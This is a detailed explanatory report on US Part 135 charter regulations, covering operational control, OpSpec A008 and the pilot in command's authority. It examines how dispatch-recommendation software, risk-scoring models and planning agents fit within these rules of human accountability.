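# Operational control and pilot-in-command responsibility when software recommends dispatch decisions under Part 135

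## How Part 135 flights are released and what the software does

Part 135 of the United States aviation regulations (Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 14 CFR) governs charter, air taxi and small commuter flights. A company needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to sell these flights, and the certificate holder is responsible for operational control, which the regulations define as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting, or terminating a flight". The pilot in command (PIC), whom the company designates for each flight, has final authority over the flight's operation and safety.

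The company and the pilot between them decide whether a trip goes, when it leaves, which aircraft and crew it uses, what route it takes and how much fuel it carries. These are dispatch decisions in the everyday sense, though Part 135 does not use the term. The sentence that makes the company responsible for operational control has been in force since 1978, when advice on these decisions came from people and paper. Charter companies now also use software that helps assign aircraft and crews, forecasts delays, scores a trip's risk and in some cases recommends whether to go.

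### The certificate, the manual and the people

Part 135 businesses range from a single pilot with one airplane to companies with fleets of jets. According to the FAA's *General Information* page for applicants, last updated in May 2023, on-demand companies may fly airplanes with up to 30 passenger seats and 7,500 pounds of payload, or any helicopter. Commuter companies may run any number of scheduled flights, but only in non-jet airplanes with nine seats or fewer. The FAA also sorts companies by size. A single-pilot operator may use only the one pilot named in its FAA authorisation, and generally needs no manual or chief pilot. A "Basic" operator may have up to five pilots and five aircraft. A standard operator has no preset limit, but must apply for each type of operation.

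The FAA grants these permissions through operations specifications (OpSpecs), a binding set of numbered paragraphs specific to each company. Paragraph A008, for example, sets out how the company controls its flights. The company also writes a general operations manual. Under the current rules in *Part 135* (2026), from the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, flight, ground and maintenance staff must use the manual, and nothing in it may contradict the OpSpecs. The manual must also include, among other things, weight-and-balance procedures and the name and title of each person who may exercise operational control.

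An FAA principal operations inspector oversees the company's flight operations, reviews its manual and prepares the OpSpecs on operational control. If the company's control looks too weak to be safe, the inspector first tries to negotiate a fix and can then amend the OpSpecs, according to *Operational Control for Air Carriers*, the FAA's 2012 draft guidance for inspectors.

Under eCFR's *§ 119.69 Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135* (2026), a company with more than one pilot must have a director of operations, a chief pilot and a director of maintenance, unless the FAA approves another arrangement. The A008 template in FAA's *Identification of Direct Employees Exercising Operational Control* (2018) sets out who does what before a flight, with separate provision for one-pilot companies. Someone, often a scheduler, matches the customer's request with an aircraft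 and a crew. A manager who is not flying the trip confirms that the crew are qualified and rested and that the aircraft is airworthy, and the pilot determines whether the flight can go safely and within the company's authorisations. For a multiengine aircraft, the company must also prepare a load manifest before each takeoff, showing among other things the number of passengers, the loaded weight, the maximum takeoff weight and the centre of gravity limits. The pilot carries a copy, checks that the required inspections have taken place, and finds out what was done about any defect still in the maintenance log after the last flight.

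In a company of five people, one person may do several of these jobs. The FAA guidance states that nobody can exercise operational control without help "in any but the simplest of flight operations", and that most companies set up separate departments for tasks such as crew scheduling and load control. Small charter companies cannot always afford separate departments, which is a large part of why software appeals to them.

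### Dispatch, following and locating

FAA guidance recognises three general systems of operational control, ranked from most to least precise and complex: flight dispatch, flight following and flight locating. How much help a pilot can count on from the ground depends a good deal on which system applies.

Scheduled airlines, which fly under Part 121, must employ FAA-certificated aircraft dispatchers. In the FAA's 2014 text, sections 121.533 and 121.535, which cover domestic and international scheduled flights, make the dispatcher and the PIC "jointly responsible for the preflight planning, delay, and dispatch release of a flight". The dispatcher then monitors the flight, passes on safety information, and must cancel or redispatch the flight if either the dispatcher or the PIC believes it cannot operate safely as planned.

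Under that arrangement, someone on the ground can provide a second check but can also add pressure to fly. In a 2016 circular, the FAA relayed a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that air carriers not suggest continuing a flight for the sake of the schedule.

Part 121 companies use flight following for supplemental operations, which are broadly their charter and cargo flights. The companies need no certificated dispatcher for these flights, although many employ them. Under § 121.537, the PIC and the director of operations share responsibility for starting, continuing, diverting and ending a flight. The director may delegate these tasks but not the responsibility for them. eCFR's *§ 121.125 Flight following system* (2026) requires centres that track departures, arrivals, diversions and mechanical delays, and give the pilot all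 the information necessary for safety. The company may hire an outside firm to provide the centres, but it remains primarily responsible for operational control.

Part 135 requires only flight locating. eCFR's *§ 135.79 Flight locating requirements* (2026) applies to flights without a filed FAA flight plan. The company must have the information that a visual flight plan would contain, know where and when it expects to hear again from an aircraft that goes out of contact, and be able to alert the FAA or a rescue service promptly if the aircraft is overdue. These requirements help people find an airplane, but not decide whether it should leave. As the safety magazine Premium On Safety (2014) pointed out, locating a flight and controlling it are separate duties, under §§ 135.79 and 135.77 respectively.

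Part 135 doesn't require a dispatcher. The company may delegate authority over a particular flight to the pilot, but not overall responsibility. Some companies hire certificated dispatchers, while others give the title "dispatcher" to people without a certificate, so customers can't rely on the title as evidence of certification.

The FAA circular *Enhanced Flight Following Center (EFFC) for Commercial Air Tour Operators* (2026) recommends that at least one qualified person on the ground join the PIC in determining whether a flight can go safely. The circular responds to a fatal tour accident in Alaska in June 2015, and following it is voluntary. The person on the ground might review the pilot's currency, the weather, the loading and the aircraft's performance, and then agree or disagree with a risk analysis. Ground staff may use unofficial weather sources, such as roadside cameras or local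 television, as grounds for a "no-go" decision but never for a "go". Designers of recommendation software might copy this rule.

The push to require dispatchers is strongest for public charters, where a company sells individual seats on flights that look like scheduled airline service but operate under the on-demand rules of Part 135. Travel Weekly's *FAA will craft regulations for public air charters* gives JSX, which serves 23 airports, as the main example and puts the limit at 30 passengers a flight. The Airline Dispatchers Federation wants the FAA to require dispatchers for these flights. In *ADF Letter of Support for Part 135 Public Charter Ops* (Jackson, 2023), the federation's president argued that passengers don't know they are flying under different safety rules, and that the regulations give joint operational control only to the captain and the dispatcher. The federation's shorter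 statement, *Part 135 Public Charter Operations*, adds that these flights closely resemble airline service and should have the same oversight.

The point about resemblance is fair. If two people should agree before 30 strangers board an airliner, it is hard to see why how the tickets are sold should change that. But Jackson doesn't compare accident rates, and the federation's members stand to gain the jobs. In 2024 the FAA said it would write new rules for public charter and study a new authority for scheduled flights in aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. NBAA (2024), the business aviation trade association, objected that the agency had signalled the outcome before doing the risk assessment it had promised.

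### Five jobs for software

Charter companies use preflight software for several different jobs, often within one product, and the differences between those jobs matter more than whether the software is labeled "AI".

The software's simplest job is calculation. A flight-planning program calculates the flight time and fuel burn for a route from forecast winds and temperatures and the aircraft's performance data. A loading program finds the centre of gravity by multiplying each weight by its distance from a fixed reference point, adding up the products and dividing by the total weight, a calculation a pilot can check by hand.

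A similar task is checking limits, where the software compares a number with a threshold. It can check whether the captain has had enough rest, whether the loaded weight is below the maximum for takeoff, and whether the forecast visibility is above the minimum. Such a program reports a pass or a fail, and its quality depends on whether the company has entered the right thresholds and current data.

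Scoring risk takes more judgment. The FAA circular on air tours describes a risk analysis tool that grades hazards by severity and likelihood. The arithmetic is simple, but someone had to decide how many points to give a gusty crosswind relative to a tired pilot, and that person may never have seen the flight being scored.

A company can also have a program learn the weights from past cases. AIN's *AI in Business Aviation* (2026) reports that Jeff Reis of MyFlight Advisor told the Corporate Jet Investor conference in Miami in November 2026 that he uses a support vector model for go/no-go decisions. This technique is much older and simpler than the language models behind chatbots. In the basic form of the technique, the designer describes each past trip with a list of numbers **x**, such as crosswind, cloud base and runway length, and labels it go or no-go. Training finds weights **w** and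 a constant *b* that make **w·x** + *b* positive for the go trips and negative for the no-go trips, as far as the examples allow, with the widest possible gap between the two groups. The program then computes the same sum for a new trip and recommends go if it is positive and no-go if it is negative.

Reis argued for simple models because they are predictable, and he advised operators to look for the simplest method that solves the problem. That advice is sound but limited. A simple model still labels a trip plus or minus when it is unlike any in the training examples, and its recommendations will be too bold if the decisions it was trained on were.

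Operators use forecasting and ranking software when the day's schedule starts to slip. FlyExclusive, a charter company, has a tool that tracks the day's flights and projects what will happen next. It uses company data and data from the FAA, the national weather agency and ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The tool can flag a late flight and the tight turnaround that will follow. It also uses the customer's location, so planners can see when a delay won't matter because the passenger is late too. The planners still have to choose what to do. A ranking program also puts their options in order, such as waiting, swapping the aircraft or calling another crew. Its ranking depends on someone having already decided how much weight to give cost relative to fatigue.

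Agents do more of the planning than other software. An agent here is a program that works through a task in several steps, gathering data and running other programs, and then proposes a plan. It might give a planner a complete recovery plan for six aircraft and nine crews, where simpler software would only warn that a flight is late. Checking that plan may take the planner nearly as long as making one.

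### Repeatable, likely and right

A program is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. The loading calculation is an example. A probabilistic system produces either a likelihood, such as a 30% chance that the aircraft arrives late, or an answer drawn from a range of likely ones. Language models usually do the latter, building text piece by piece from probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

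Matt Liotta, FlyExclusive's chief business officer, told the Miami audience that a person who heard "cleared for runway" but missed the number would not guess one, but a language model will output a number anyway. He said AI might be right 99.99% of the time, but some things in this business have to be right every time. A check with that accuracy, run once on each of 50,000 flights, would still be wrong on about five of them.

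Liotta's remedy is to have the AI call a deterministic tool and use the result. The fuel figure will then be correct for the inputs the tool received, but the language model may have passed it the wrong airport or may misreport the figure afterwards. The tool's answer can also be wrong because its inputs are wrong. If the forecast winds are wrong, a flight-planning program will produce the same wrong fuel figure every time it runs. The support vector model fits partly in both categories, since its answers are repeatable once it is trained but are still only generalisations from past trips.

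### Who sells what to whom

FlyExclusive also offers its own software, Contrails FMS, free to other Part 135 companies, and in October 2026 Fly Alliance agreed to replace its entire existing system with it. Corporate Jet Investor's *flyExclusive signs Fly Alliance to AI-powered Contrails FMS* lists scheduling, crew compliance, dispatch, maintenance visibility and disruption recovery among its functions, along with "AI-assisted workflows", and puts Fly Alliance's operation at more than 50,000 dispatched legs. FlyExclusive's founder, Jim Segrave, said he gives the software away because he wants to know when other companies' airplanes are available, so that each company can book flights on the other's. That is legitimate, but it means that the software that helps one certificate holder run its flights comes from another with an interest in keeping the airplanes busy.

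In October 2026, Jeppesen ForeFlight, which makes flight-planning software, unveiled three AI agents for airlines on its Airflow platform. Trip Trading is for crew members who want to swap flights with one another, and Target Mastery assists the people who draw up crew schedules. If a crew or an aircraft drops out, Augmented Ops Control compares the ways the airline could respond. According to *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* (Ryan, 2026), the company plans versions for business and military aviation and expects a broader rollout early in 2027.

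The company says Airflow supplies the information and reasoning behind each recommendation, and that human operators remain responsible for acting on it. *Jeppesen Brings AI Agents to ForeFlight* (Daleo, 2026) also reports its claims that the agents work from certified aviation data and that customers can set the level of human oversight. All of these claims come from the vendor, which is still seeking companies for the product's development phase. The last claim is also slightly at odds with the promise that people decide, because customers who can set the level of oversight can presumably lower it.

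At an airline, a certificated dispatcher and the captain are jointly responsible for releasing each flight, even when Augmented Ops Control proposes the plan. If charter companies adopt a similar agent, the first person to see its plan may be a scheduler with no certificate, and the next may be the pilot who has to fly it.

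## What operational control means and who may exercise it

If approving the plan is an exercise of operational control, that scheduler may do it only if named in the company's manual. Two rules and one OpSpec paragraph settle most of what counts as operational control and who may exercise it, though none of them mentions software.

### The definition, word by word

eCFR's *General definitions*, which is § 1.1 of the regulations, defines operational control as "the exercise of authority over initiating, conducting or terminating a ...". It defines the term only "with respect to a flight".

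The phrase "with respect to a flight" means that operational control is determined separately for each flight. A charter company may control an airplane's morning flight but have no role in its afternoon flight, when the owner takes it on a private trip. Owning or managing an aircraft therefore doesn't determine who controls a particular flight.

"Authority" is a particular person's power to decide whether the flight goes or stays. A forecaster who is right every morning does not have this authority, because a forecast is only advice. "Exercise" means that someone must use the power, so it is unclear whether a manager who formally holds it but approves whatever the software recommends is exercising it.

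The "or" in "initiating, conducting or terminating" means that authority over any one of the three is enough, so someone who can only cancel flights still exercises operational control. This matters for software that blocks a release when, for example, a captain's rest hours fall short. The block is a sensible safety feature, but if nobody at the company can lift it, the software stops flights without any person deciding to stop them.

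To "operate" an aircraft means to use it, cause its use or authorise its use, with or without legal control of it. More than one party can operate the same aircraft at once. Operational control is narrower because it depends on authority over the particular flight.

### Responsibility, authority and tasks

Section 135.77 applies the definition to charter companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2008), each certificate holder "is responsible for operational control" and must list in its manual "the name and title of each person" it authorises to exercise it. CustomsMobile's reprint, checked in February 2026, has the same wording.

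So the company has the responsibility, and the people it names have the authority. The sentence doesn't cover the work itself, such as gathering weather information, calculating fuel or drafting a crew assignment. In ordinary speech, "control" can mean the responsibility, the authority or the work, and much confusion about software comes from switching between these meanings.

Responsibility means answering to the FAA for the flight, and it stays with the company. Authority is the power to decide, and the company can delegate it to people on its list. The company can assign tasks to almost any competent person, contractor or program, provided it makes sure they are done properly. Suppose a vendor's program computes the fuel for a trip, the director of operations approves the aircraft and crew, and the captain accepts the flight. The program performs a task, the director and the captain exercise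 authority, and the company is responsible for operational control throughout.

In the FAA's draft guidance for inspectors, operational control functions include preflight planning, preparing releases, passing on weather and airport notices, scheduling aircraft and crews, monitoring flights, and deciding whether to delay, cancel or continue them. A more detailed list adds designating the PIC, specifying the weather, loading and fuel conditions under which a flight may go, and ensuring that each flight meets those conditions before it leaves.

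These lists mix decisions with work. Cancelling a flight is a decision and watching its progress is mostly work, while crew scheduling can be either. A scheduler who proposes a crew for the chief pilot to approve has done a task, but one who assigns the crew without needing anyone's approval has exercised authority and belongs on the company's list. The guidance doesn't state this test, but it is the most natural way to reconcile a long list of functions with a rule that requires names only for people with authority.

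The FAA counts scheduling as part of operational control. This includes assigning aircraft and crews, which the newer planning agents do and which companies may be tempted to regard as office work that comes before the real decision.

The same guidance states that companies "cannot under any circumstances contract responsibility for operational control". A company can hire outside help, but it must ensure that contract staff have the right training and follow its procedures, must have an effective way of keeping responsibility when they don't, and must define the arrangement fully in its manual. Similarly, the guidance allows a company to subscribe to a commercial charting or airport data service but makes it responsible for ensuring that the information it uses is accurate and complete. That rule fits a software subscription well, although a chart is much easier to check than a ranking of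 recovery plans.

The guidance also warns people without operational control not to pressure those who have it. A sales manager with an impatient customer, for example, might be tempted to do so.

### How OpSpec A008 came to its present form

Section 135.77 omits many details, such as whether an aircraft's owner may choose the pilots. The FAA supplied these details through OpSpec A008, which it rewrote in response to the 2005 crash of a Challenger charter jet at Teterboro, according to AVweb's *FAA Issues “Operational Control” Guidance*. The FAA was concerned about uncertified businesses running charters under someone else's certificate.

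The FAA issued the revision on December 28, 2006. Shackelford's *FAA Issues Final Operational Control Notice*, a law firm's summary, reports that some operators thought it repeated existing requirements, while others thought it took a more restrictive view of them. On the rollout's target date, March 15, 2007, about 20 percent of Part 135 certificate holders still lacked the amended paragraphs, according to Shackelford's *FAA Issues Revised Guidance on Operational Control*.

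In May 2007 the FAA issued 37 pages of further guidance on leases, payments, insurance and other matters. AIN's *FAA Issues Updated Operational Control Guidance* (2007) reported that the FAA had clarified, as trade associations wanted, that the certificate holder doesn't have to own the aircraft and that a pilot can remain on the aircraft owner's payroll.

The FAA then ordered that every Part 135 certificate holder be inspected between July and December 2007. Under the FAA's *Special Emphasis Inspection* (2007), inspectors could let a company correct small discrepancies on the spot, but a company with an unacceptable system of control would be suspended until it complied. Renting out the certificate "typically warrants emergency revocation action".

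A revision in December 2018 clarified which managers must be direct employees. The notice that carried it lapsed a year later, according to FAA records, but the agency had planned to move its contents into Order 8900.1, the inspectors' permanent handbook. Two notices from 2025 do not replace it, though they are easy to mistake for replacements. FAA's *OpSpec A008, IASA Category 2 Operational Restrictions, Operational Control, Aeronautical Weather* (2025) applies to foreign airlines. FAA's *New B033 Authorization, Revision to A002 Authorization* (2025) revises the definitions in OpSpec A002, for Part 135 companies among others, but not the control provisions in A008. A company is bound by the A008 in its own OpSpecs, so anyone relying on the 2018 template should check it against that document.

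### What A008 requires

Under the 2018 template, the company keeps all responsibility for operational control, including responsibility for the "actions or inactions" of its employees and agents. This responsibility is "not transferable to any other person or entity", and it overrides any agreement to the contrary, whether written, oral or implied. A clause in a software contract that made the vendor responsible for release decisions would not relieve the company of anything in the FAA's eyes. (The template separately bars certain agreements with aircraft owners that shift liability.)

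The company also may not "transfer, surrender, abrogate, or share operational control responsibility with any party". Most of the surrounding prohibitions concern another business taking over, such as an aircraft owner, a franchisee, or a company trading under a borrowed name. With software, the worry is that nobody has control because everyone assumes the program has dealt with it. A less prominent clause is more useful here because it requires a system for ensuring that "no surrender or loss of operational control exists", and a company can lose control without anyone else gaining it. The clause appears among provisions on aircraft agreements, so applying it to software is an inference, though a reasonable one.

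Under the leasing rules, a certificate holder generally can't lease an aircraft and crew together from an owner who lacks airline or charter authority of its own. The FAA treats a lease as falling under this ban if the owner can veto the certificate holder's choice of pilots so that only the owner's pilots can be used. This power to refuse is enough to compromise the certificate holder's control, even though the owner never orders a flight to leave. A certificate holder might consider this before buying software whose rejection of a flight only the vendor can override.

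Before a flight or series of flights, the template requires a manager to make a finding on the crew and aircraft, and a pilot to determine whether the flight can go. The manager or designee must be a direct employee. The aircraft must be airworthy and appear in OpSpec D085, the company's list of authorised aircraft.

The pilot makes the finding about the flight on the company's behalf and under its procedures. The manual must give the names, titles, duties and authority of pilots who make this finding. A captain who accepts a flight therefore exercises some of the company's authority, in addition to the authority every PIC has under separate rules. For both findings, the person must "determine and have sufficient knowledge of" the facts, and it is hard to say how much of that knowledge can come from a screen.

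The phrase "series of flights" allows one finding to cover several legs. But A008 still requires a person to make that finding before the flights begin. A company can't satisfy it merely by having the director of operations approve the software's rules in January and letting the program apply them until December.

Crew members must be employees or agents of the company throughout a Part 135 trip, including their duties before and after the flight. A pilot paid by the aircraft's owner can qualify as an agent. According to a 2013 article in Aviation Business Journal, such pilots must first sign an agency agreement, which ensures that they know who they are working for.

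Under the template, the company must also make sure its pilots know that they may face FAA enforcement if they follow directions from an aircraft owner, or any other private outsider, that contradict the company's. Air traffic control instructions, safety-of-flight information and the PIC's emergency authority are exempt.

When a new departure time appears on a captain's tablet, the captain may not be able to tell whether an authorised manager approved it or a vendor's program generated it. Premium On Safety gives advice on a similar problem with charter brokers. Brokers never have operational control, and if one passes an operational change directly to the crew, the crew must bring in someone who does have authority. A company could apply the same rule to messages that no named person has sent.

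### When the company is one pilot

The template has two versions for the smallest companies. Under OpSpec A040, a single pilot does all the flying. Under OpSpec A039, the company has one PIC but may use named seconds in command, and the PIC is responsible for making sure they are qualified. In both versions, the PIC must know the company's OpSpecs well enough to determine whether a flight can go safely and lawfully. The PIC also files the flight plan and reports any emergency, though under A039 a second in command must report it if the PIC can't.

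A single-pilot company has no general operations manual, so its procedures go into the OpSpec, according to AviationPros' *Operational Control Untangled*. It also has no manager who isn't flying the trip, so the pilot checks their own rest and qualifications with no colleague to object.

Software might do the most good in these companies, since it can supply a second check where there would otherwise be none. But they also have the fewest people who could catch a bad recommendation. If the pilot is tired and the program indicates that the flight can go, nobody else at the company will question whether it should.

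### The two tiers

FAA guidance divides operational control into two tiers. First-tier control belongs to management, most often the director of operations and the chief pilot. Pilots and other authorised staff exercise second-tier control, which covers a particular flight. Under A008, a pilot who exercises second-tier control may be an agent of the company.

Anyone with first-tier control must be a direct employee. The FAA explains that the company must have some control over the person, who must be "on your books" and receive a W-2, the US tax form that reports an employee's wages.

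The 2018 revision shows how strictly the FAA applies the test. A director of maintenance may work for an outside repair station and still hold the post at the charter company, if the FAA's maintenance inspector and the company find that the arrangement works. But a director of maintenance who is not a direct employee, however experienced, may not exercise operational control for the company. An outside software company is very unlikely to qualify if even this manager, who holds one of the three management posts that the regulations ordinarily require, does not.

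The notice doesn't explain why employment matters so much. The most likely reason is that a company can direct, discipline and dismiss its employees, and the FAA can find them. A company has some of the same power over software, because it can configure it and switch it off, but it can't hold a program accountable for a careless decision.

Someone who can exercise first-tier control must also be available whenever flights are operating. According to ARGUS's *PRISM IEP Checklist Ops 12 2024 Part 135 Operational Control* (2024), a checklist for auditing charter companies, another qualified person must be available whenever the usual one is absent, and the manual and the OpSpecs must list the same people. So a company whose software can replan the fleet overnight still needs a manager who can be reached at that hour.

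### Could software or its vendor be on the list?

Section 1.1 defines a "person" as an individual, firm, partnership, corporation, company, association or governmental entity, including "a trustee, receiver, assignee, or similar representative" of any of these. A program is none of them. Acting for the company does not make a software agent a "similar representative", because trustees, receivers and assignees are people or organisations that hold legal rights and duties on behalf of others, and a program holds neither. The requirement of a "name and title" also supports this reading, since software has a product name but no position in the company.

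The qualification rules are another obstacle. eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter* requires "anyone in a position to exercise control over operations" to be qualified through training, experience and expertise. To the extent of their responsibilities, they must also have a "full understanding" of safe operating practices, the federal aviation regulations, the company's OpSpecs and manual, and the maintenance requirements.

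This requirement alone may not rule out software. A current language model could probably answer questions about a company's manual better than many new managers could, and people will argue about whether that amounts to understanding. But the rule also requires these people to "discharge their duties" so as to meet the law and keep operations safe, and a program has no duties to discharge, however capable it becomes.

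The vendor is a harder case because a corporation is a "person" under § 1.1. It still can't exercise first-tier control, because a corporation can't be an employee. The texts are less clear about second-tier control. A pilot who is an agent can exercise it, and a corporation can also be an agent. But § 135.77 requires a title as well as a name, and § 119.69 requires training and experience. These requirements suit individuals much better than companies. Giving another company a general power to release flights would also come very close to the sharing of authority that A008 forbids.

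An individual who works for the vendor has a better chance of being authorized. A charter company might, for example, hire an experienced dispatcher from a software firm's support desk, sign an agency agreement and name that dispatcher in its manual for second-tier work. The A008 template covers agents who serve as crew members but doesn't mention dispatchers, so the company would need to ask its FAA inspector. If the inspector agreed, the dispatcher, not the software, would have authority as a person acting for the charter company.

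| Candidate | A "person" under § 1.1? | First-tier control? | Second-tier control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | No | No | No |
| The vendor company | Yes | No, because it can't be a direct employee | Doubtful |
| A qualified individual employed by the vendor | Yes | Not unless the charter company also employs that person directly | Possibly, as an agent named in the manual |
| The charter company's own qualified scheduler | Yes | Only as a manager's designee | Yes, if the company authorises and names the scheduler |

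Supplying software gives a vendor no authority over its customer's flights, even if the vendor is itself a charter company. FlyExclusive supplies Contrails FMS to Fly Alliance, but A008 would forbid an arrangement in which Fly Alliance shared authority over its flights with FlyExclusive.

A company can still use scheduling programs, fuel calculators and even planning agents to perform tasks without listing them. If a program's output takes effect without a decision by someone named in the manual, the company would remain responsible for the flight but would have trouble showing who exercised operational control.

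### A different arrangement: fractional ownership

Federal rules divide responsibility differently for fractional ownership than for Part 135 operations. In fractional ownership, customers buy shares of an aircraft, usually at least one-sixteenth, and a management company looks after the fleet. The owners agree to lease their aircraft to one another, so a customer often flies in another owner's airplane. These flights generally come under Part 91, the rules for private flying.

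*Clarification of Operational Control*, an annotated copy of § 91.1009 from the training company Angle of Attack, sets out when an owner has operational control. Broadly, a programme aircraft must be carrying passengers or property of the owner's choosing at the owner's direction. When the same aircraft flies under Part 121 or Part 135, the certificate holder has operational control, not the owner.

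Section 91.1011, quoted in Angle of Attack's *Operational Control Responsibilities and Delegation*, makes the owner in control "ultimately responsible" for safety and compliance. The owner may delegate some or all of the tasks to the programme manager and rely on the manager's expertise, in which case both are "jointly and individually responsible for compliance". Under § 91.1013, in Angle of Attack's *Operational Control Briefing and Acknowledgment*, the manager must brief owners on these responsibilities when they sign a contract, and the owners must sign an acknowledgment.

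Many people doubted that fractional owners could have operational control when the FAA proposed it. According to the FAA's *Regulation of Fractional Aircraft Ownership Programs and On Demand Operations* (2003), the Teamsters union objected that most owners "know little about the aircraft" and understand even less about releasing a flight. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority thought that an owner would in practice do little more than choose a competent manager. Another commenter said that most owners had never seen the aircraft they partly owned.

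The FAA answered that owners choose the aircraft type, the management company and the terms of the programme, and have the right to inspect and audit the manager's safety records. It compared these owners to aircraft owners who hire a maintenance shop and remain responsible for the aircraft. It also warned that it could penalise the owner, the manager or both.

The critics described more accurately how these flights work. Choosing a management company and having access to its records gives an owner little control over whether a given flight leaves in freezing rain, and the FAA itself accepted that the size and complexity of these programmes limit an individual owner's ability to direct the operation. But the rule follows the older model of traditional aircraft management, in which an owner hires experts to run the aircraft and keeps responsibility for operational control, with or without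 aviation expertise. The FAA kept that principle for the larger programmes and defined the responsibilities and safety standards that it thought would let owners exercise control effectively.

The FAA set stricter rules for airlines and charter companies because their passengers have no control over the aircraft and no responsibility for it. The business that sells the flight must therefore take on both.

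A charter company that buys planning software is in some ways like the fractional owner. It relies on expertise it may not have, and it may know little about how its supplier reaches a result. But the fractional programme's manager holds FAA authorisations, called management specifications, and shares responsibility for compliance with the owner under § 91.1011. Section 135.77 does not assign a software vendor any such responsibility, so the charter company remains solely responsible for operational control even if it relies on the vendor just as heavily.

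## What the pilot in command must be and may decide

The charter company is responsible for operational control, but it can't send out a flight on its own, because the pilot in command must meet federal standards and can refuse to go. Most of those standards are numbers and dates that a program can check, but the pilot's authority is much broader and harder to reduce to a checklist.

### Final authority over one aircraft

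The eCFR's text of § 1.1 requires a pilot in command to have final authority and responsibility, to be designated before or during the flight, and to hold the appropriate ratings for the aircraft. A program can't meet the last requirement because it holds no ratings.

eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the PIC "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. Although this rule is in Part 91, it covers charter flights too, because Part 135's flight rules add to those in Part 91 and don't replace them. "Final" means that nobody at the company can overrule the pilot on how to operate the aircraft. It doesn't free the pilot from the regulations, and it doesn't reach beyond that aircraft. A captain can turn down a trip but can't order the scheduler to give it to another crew.

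Section 135.109 of eCFR's *Part 135—Operating Requirements* requires the company to designate a pilot in command for each flight, and that pilot stays in command "at all times during that flight". A manager can choose a different captain before departure, but can't replace the captain in the air for disliking a plan the software produced.

Under § 91.3, the PIC may also deviate from any Part 91 rule as far as needed to meet an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, and must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. Section 135.19 gives the PIC the same authority over Part 135 rules in an emergency that involves the safety of people or property. In such an emergency, the company may deviate only from the rules on aircraft, equipment and weather minimums. Anyone who deviates under § 135.19 must report to the FAA within ten working days, whether or not the FAA asks.

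As written, § 135.19 applies to emergencies on the ground as well as in the air, while the exception in § 91.3 applies only in flight. Planning software should accommodate both rules. For example, it should be able to calculate a route to an airport outside the company's usual list, because the law may let the pilot go there in an emergency.

### What the pilot must know before leaving

eCFR's *§ 91.103 Preflight action* requires the PIC to "become familiar with all available information concerning that flight". For every flight, this includes runway lengths and the aircraft's takeoff and landing distances. Some flights leave the vicinity of the airport or operate under instrument flight rules (IFR), which allow pilots to fly in cloud. For these the pilot must also know the weather reports and forecasts, the fuel requirements, the alternatives if the plan fails, and any delays that air traffic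 control has passed on.

Nobody can take "all available information" quite literally now that a tablet can show more weather data than a pilot could read in a day. The FAA accepts that pilots will brief themselves with commercial products, and FAA's *Pilot’s Guide to a Preflight Briefing* (2021) offers advice on doing so. But the listed items are a minimum, and a green "go" on a screen is none of them. A pilot who reads only the recommendation hasn't met the rule, even if the recommendation is right. The reverse also seems true. If the program displays a warning, the warning is available information, and the pilot should know about it. (Whether the FAA would excuse a pilot who relied on a wrong figure is a separate question.)

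Under § 135.71, the PIC may not begin a flight without determining that the required airworthiness inspections have been done. The company's manual must include a procedure for making sure the pilot knows this, and a maintenance-tracking program could supply the information. The manual must also include a procedure for giving captains the information they need before flying a route and into an airport they haven't flown in the past 90 days. A recovery tool that treats all qualified captains as interchangeable could easily leave no time for this.

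Under Section 135.69, a company or pilot that knows of conditions that are a hazard to safe operations, including airport or runway conditions, must restrict or suspend operations until someone corrects them. Premium On Safety concluded from this that the company should also consider the loading, route and weather before a flight, and that doing so while quoting a price, perhaps weeks ahead, "hardly qualifies as exercising operational control". The same criticism would apply to a program that approves a trip at booking and never reassesses it.

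The duty depends on what the company or pilot "knows", which is hard to determine when software monitors conditions. If a program receives a report of ice on a runway and sends an alert that nobody reads, the rule leaves unclear whether the company knows about the ice. A company would be unwise to assume that it doesn't, since it bought the program to detect such conditions.

### Certificates, hours and checks

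The minimum qualifications for a PIC depend on the aircraft and on whether the flight operates under IFR or visual flight rules (VFR), under which pilots navigate and avoid other traffic largely by looking outside. eCFR's *§ 135.243 Pilot in command qualifications* sets these minimums for airplanes:

| Flight | Minimum certificate | Minimum experience in § 135.243 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers in a jet, in an airplane with 10 or more passenger seats, or in a multiengine airplane on a commuter service | Airline transport pilot, the highest grade | No separate figure |
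| Other flights under VFR | Commercial pilot | 500 hours as a pilot, including 100 hours of cross-country flying, 25 of them at night |
| Other flights under IFR | Commercial pilot | 1,200 hours as a pilot, including 500 cross-country, 100 at night and 75 on instruments, at least 50 of those in actual flight |

Airplane pilots with a commercial certificate also need an instrument rating, even for VFR flights, apart from a narrow exception for isolated areas.

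eCFR's *Subpart G—Crewmember Testing Requirements* sets out the tests the pilot must then keep passing. Every 12 months, under § 135.293, the pilot takes a written or oral test on subjects including the regulations, the company's OpSpecs and manual, the aircraft, weight and balance, and weather. The pilot must also pass a competency check in the aircraft, showing that they are its "obvious master" and that the outcome of each manoeuvre is "never in doubt". For IFR flights, § 135.297 adds an instrument check every six months, which can double as the competency check for that type of aircraft. Under § 135.299, a PIC must also pass an annual line check, in which they fly at least one leg of a route while a check pilot judges whether they perform a PIC's duties satisfactorily.

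Scheduling software can track all of this, but the programmer needs to read the rules closely. The periods run by calendar month, so a pilot who passes a 12-month check on March 3 remains current through March 31 of the next year. A check completed a month early or late counts as completed in the month it was due.

Section 135.89 covers only when pilots must use oxygen. Its heading begins "Pilot requirements", which can mislead people looking for rules on pilots' qualifications or authority.

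None of the listed test subjects specifically covers judging a computer's recommendation. The closest is "new equipment, procedures, or techniques, as appropriate", in § 135.293. A company that introduces a go/no-go program could use that item to test whether its captains know what data the program uses and what it leaves out. That would be worth doing, since a captain can be the obvious master of an airplane without knowing how the program reached its score.

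### Two keys

A Part 135 flight in effect needs approval from both the company and the PIC, though no single rule describes it this way. The company gives its approval when it assigns the aircraft and crew and a manager makes the findings that OpSpec A008 requires. The PIC gives approval by determining that the flight can go safely and accepting it. Either can stop the flight by withholding approval, and § 135.69 requires each of them to do so on learning of a hazard.

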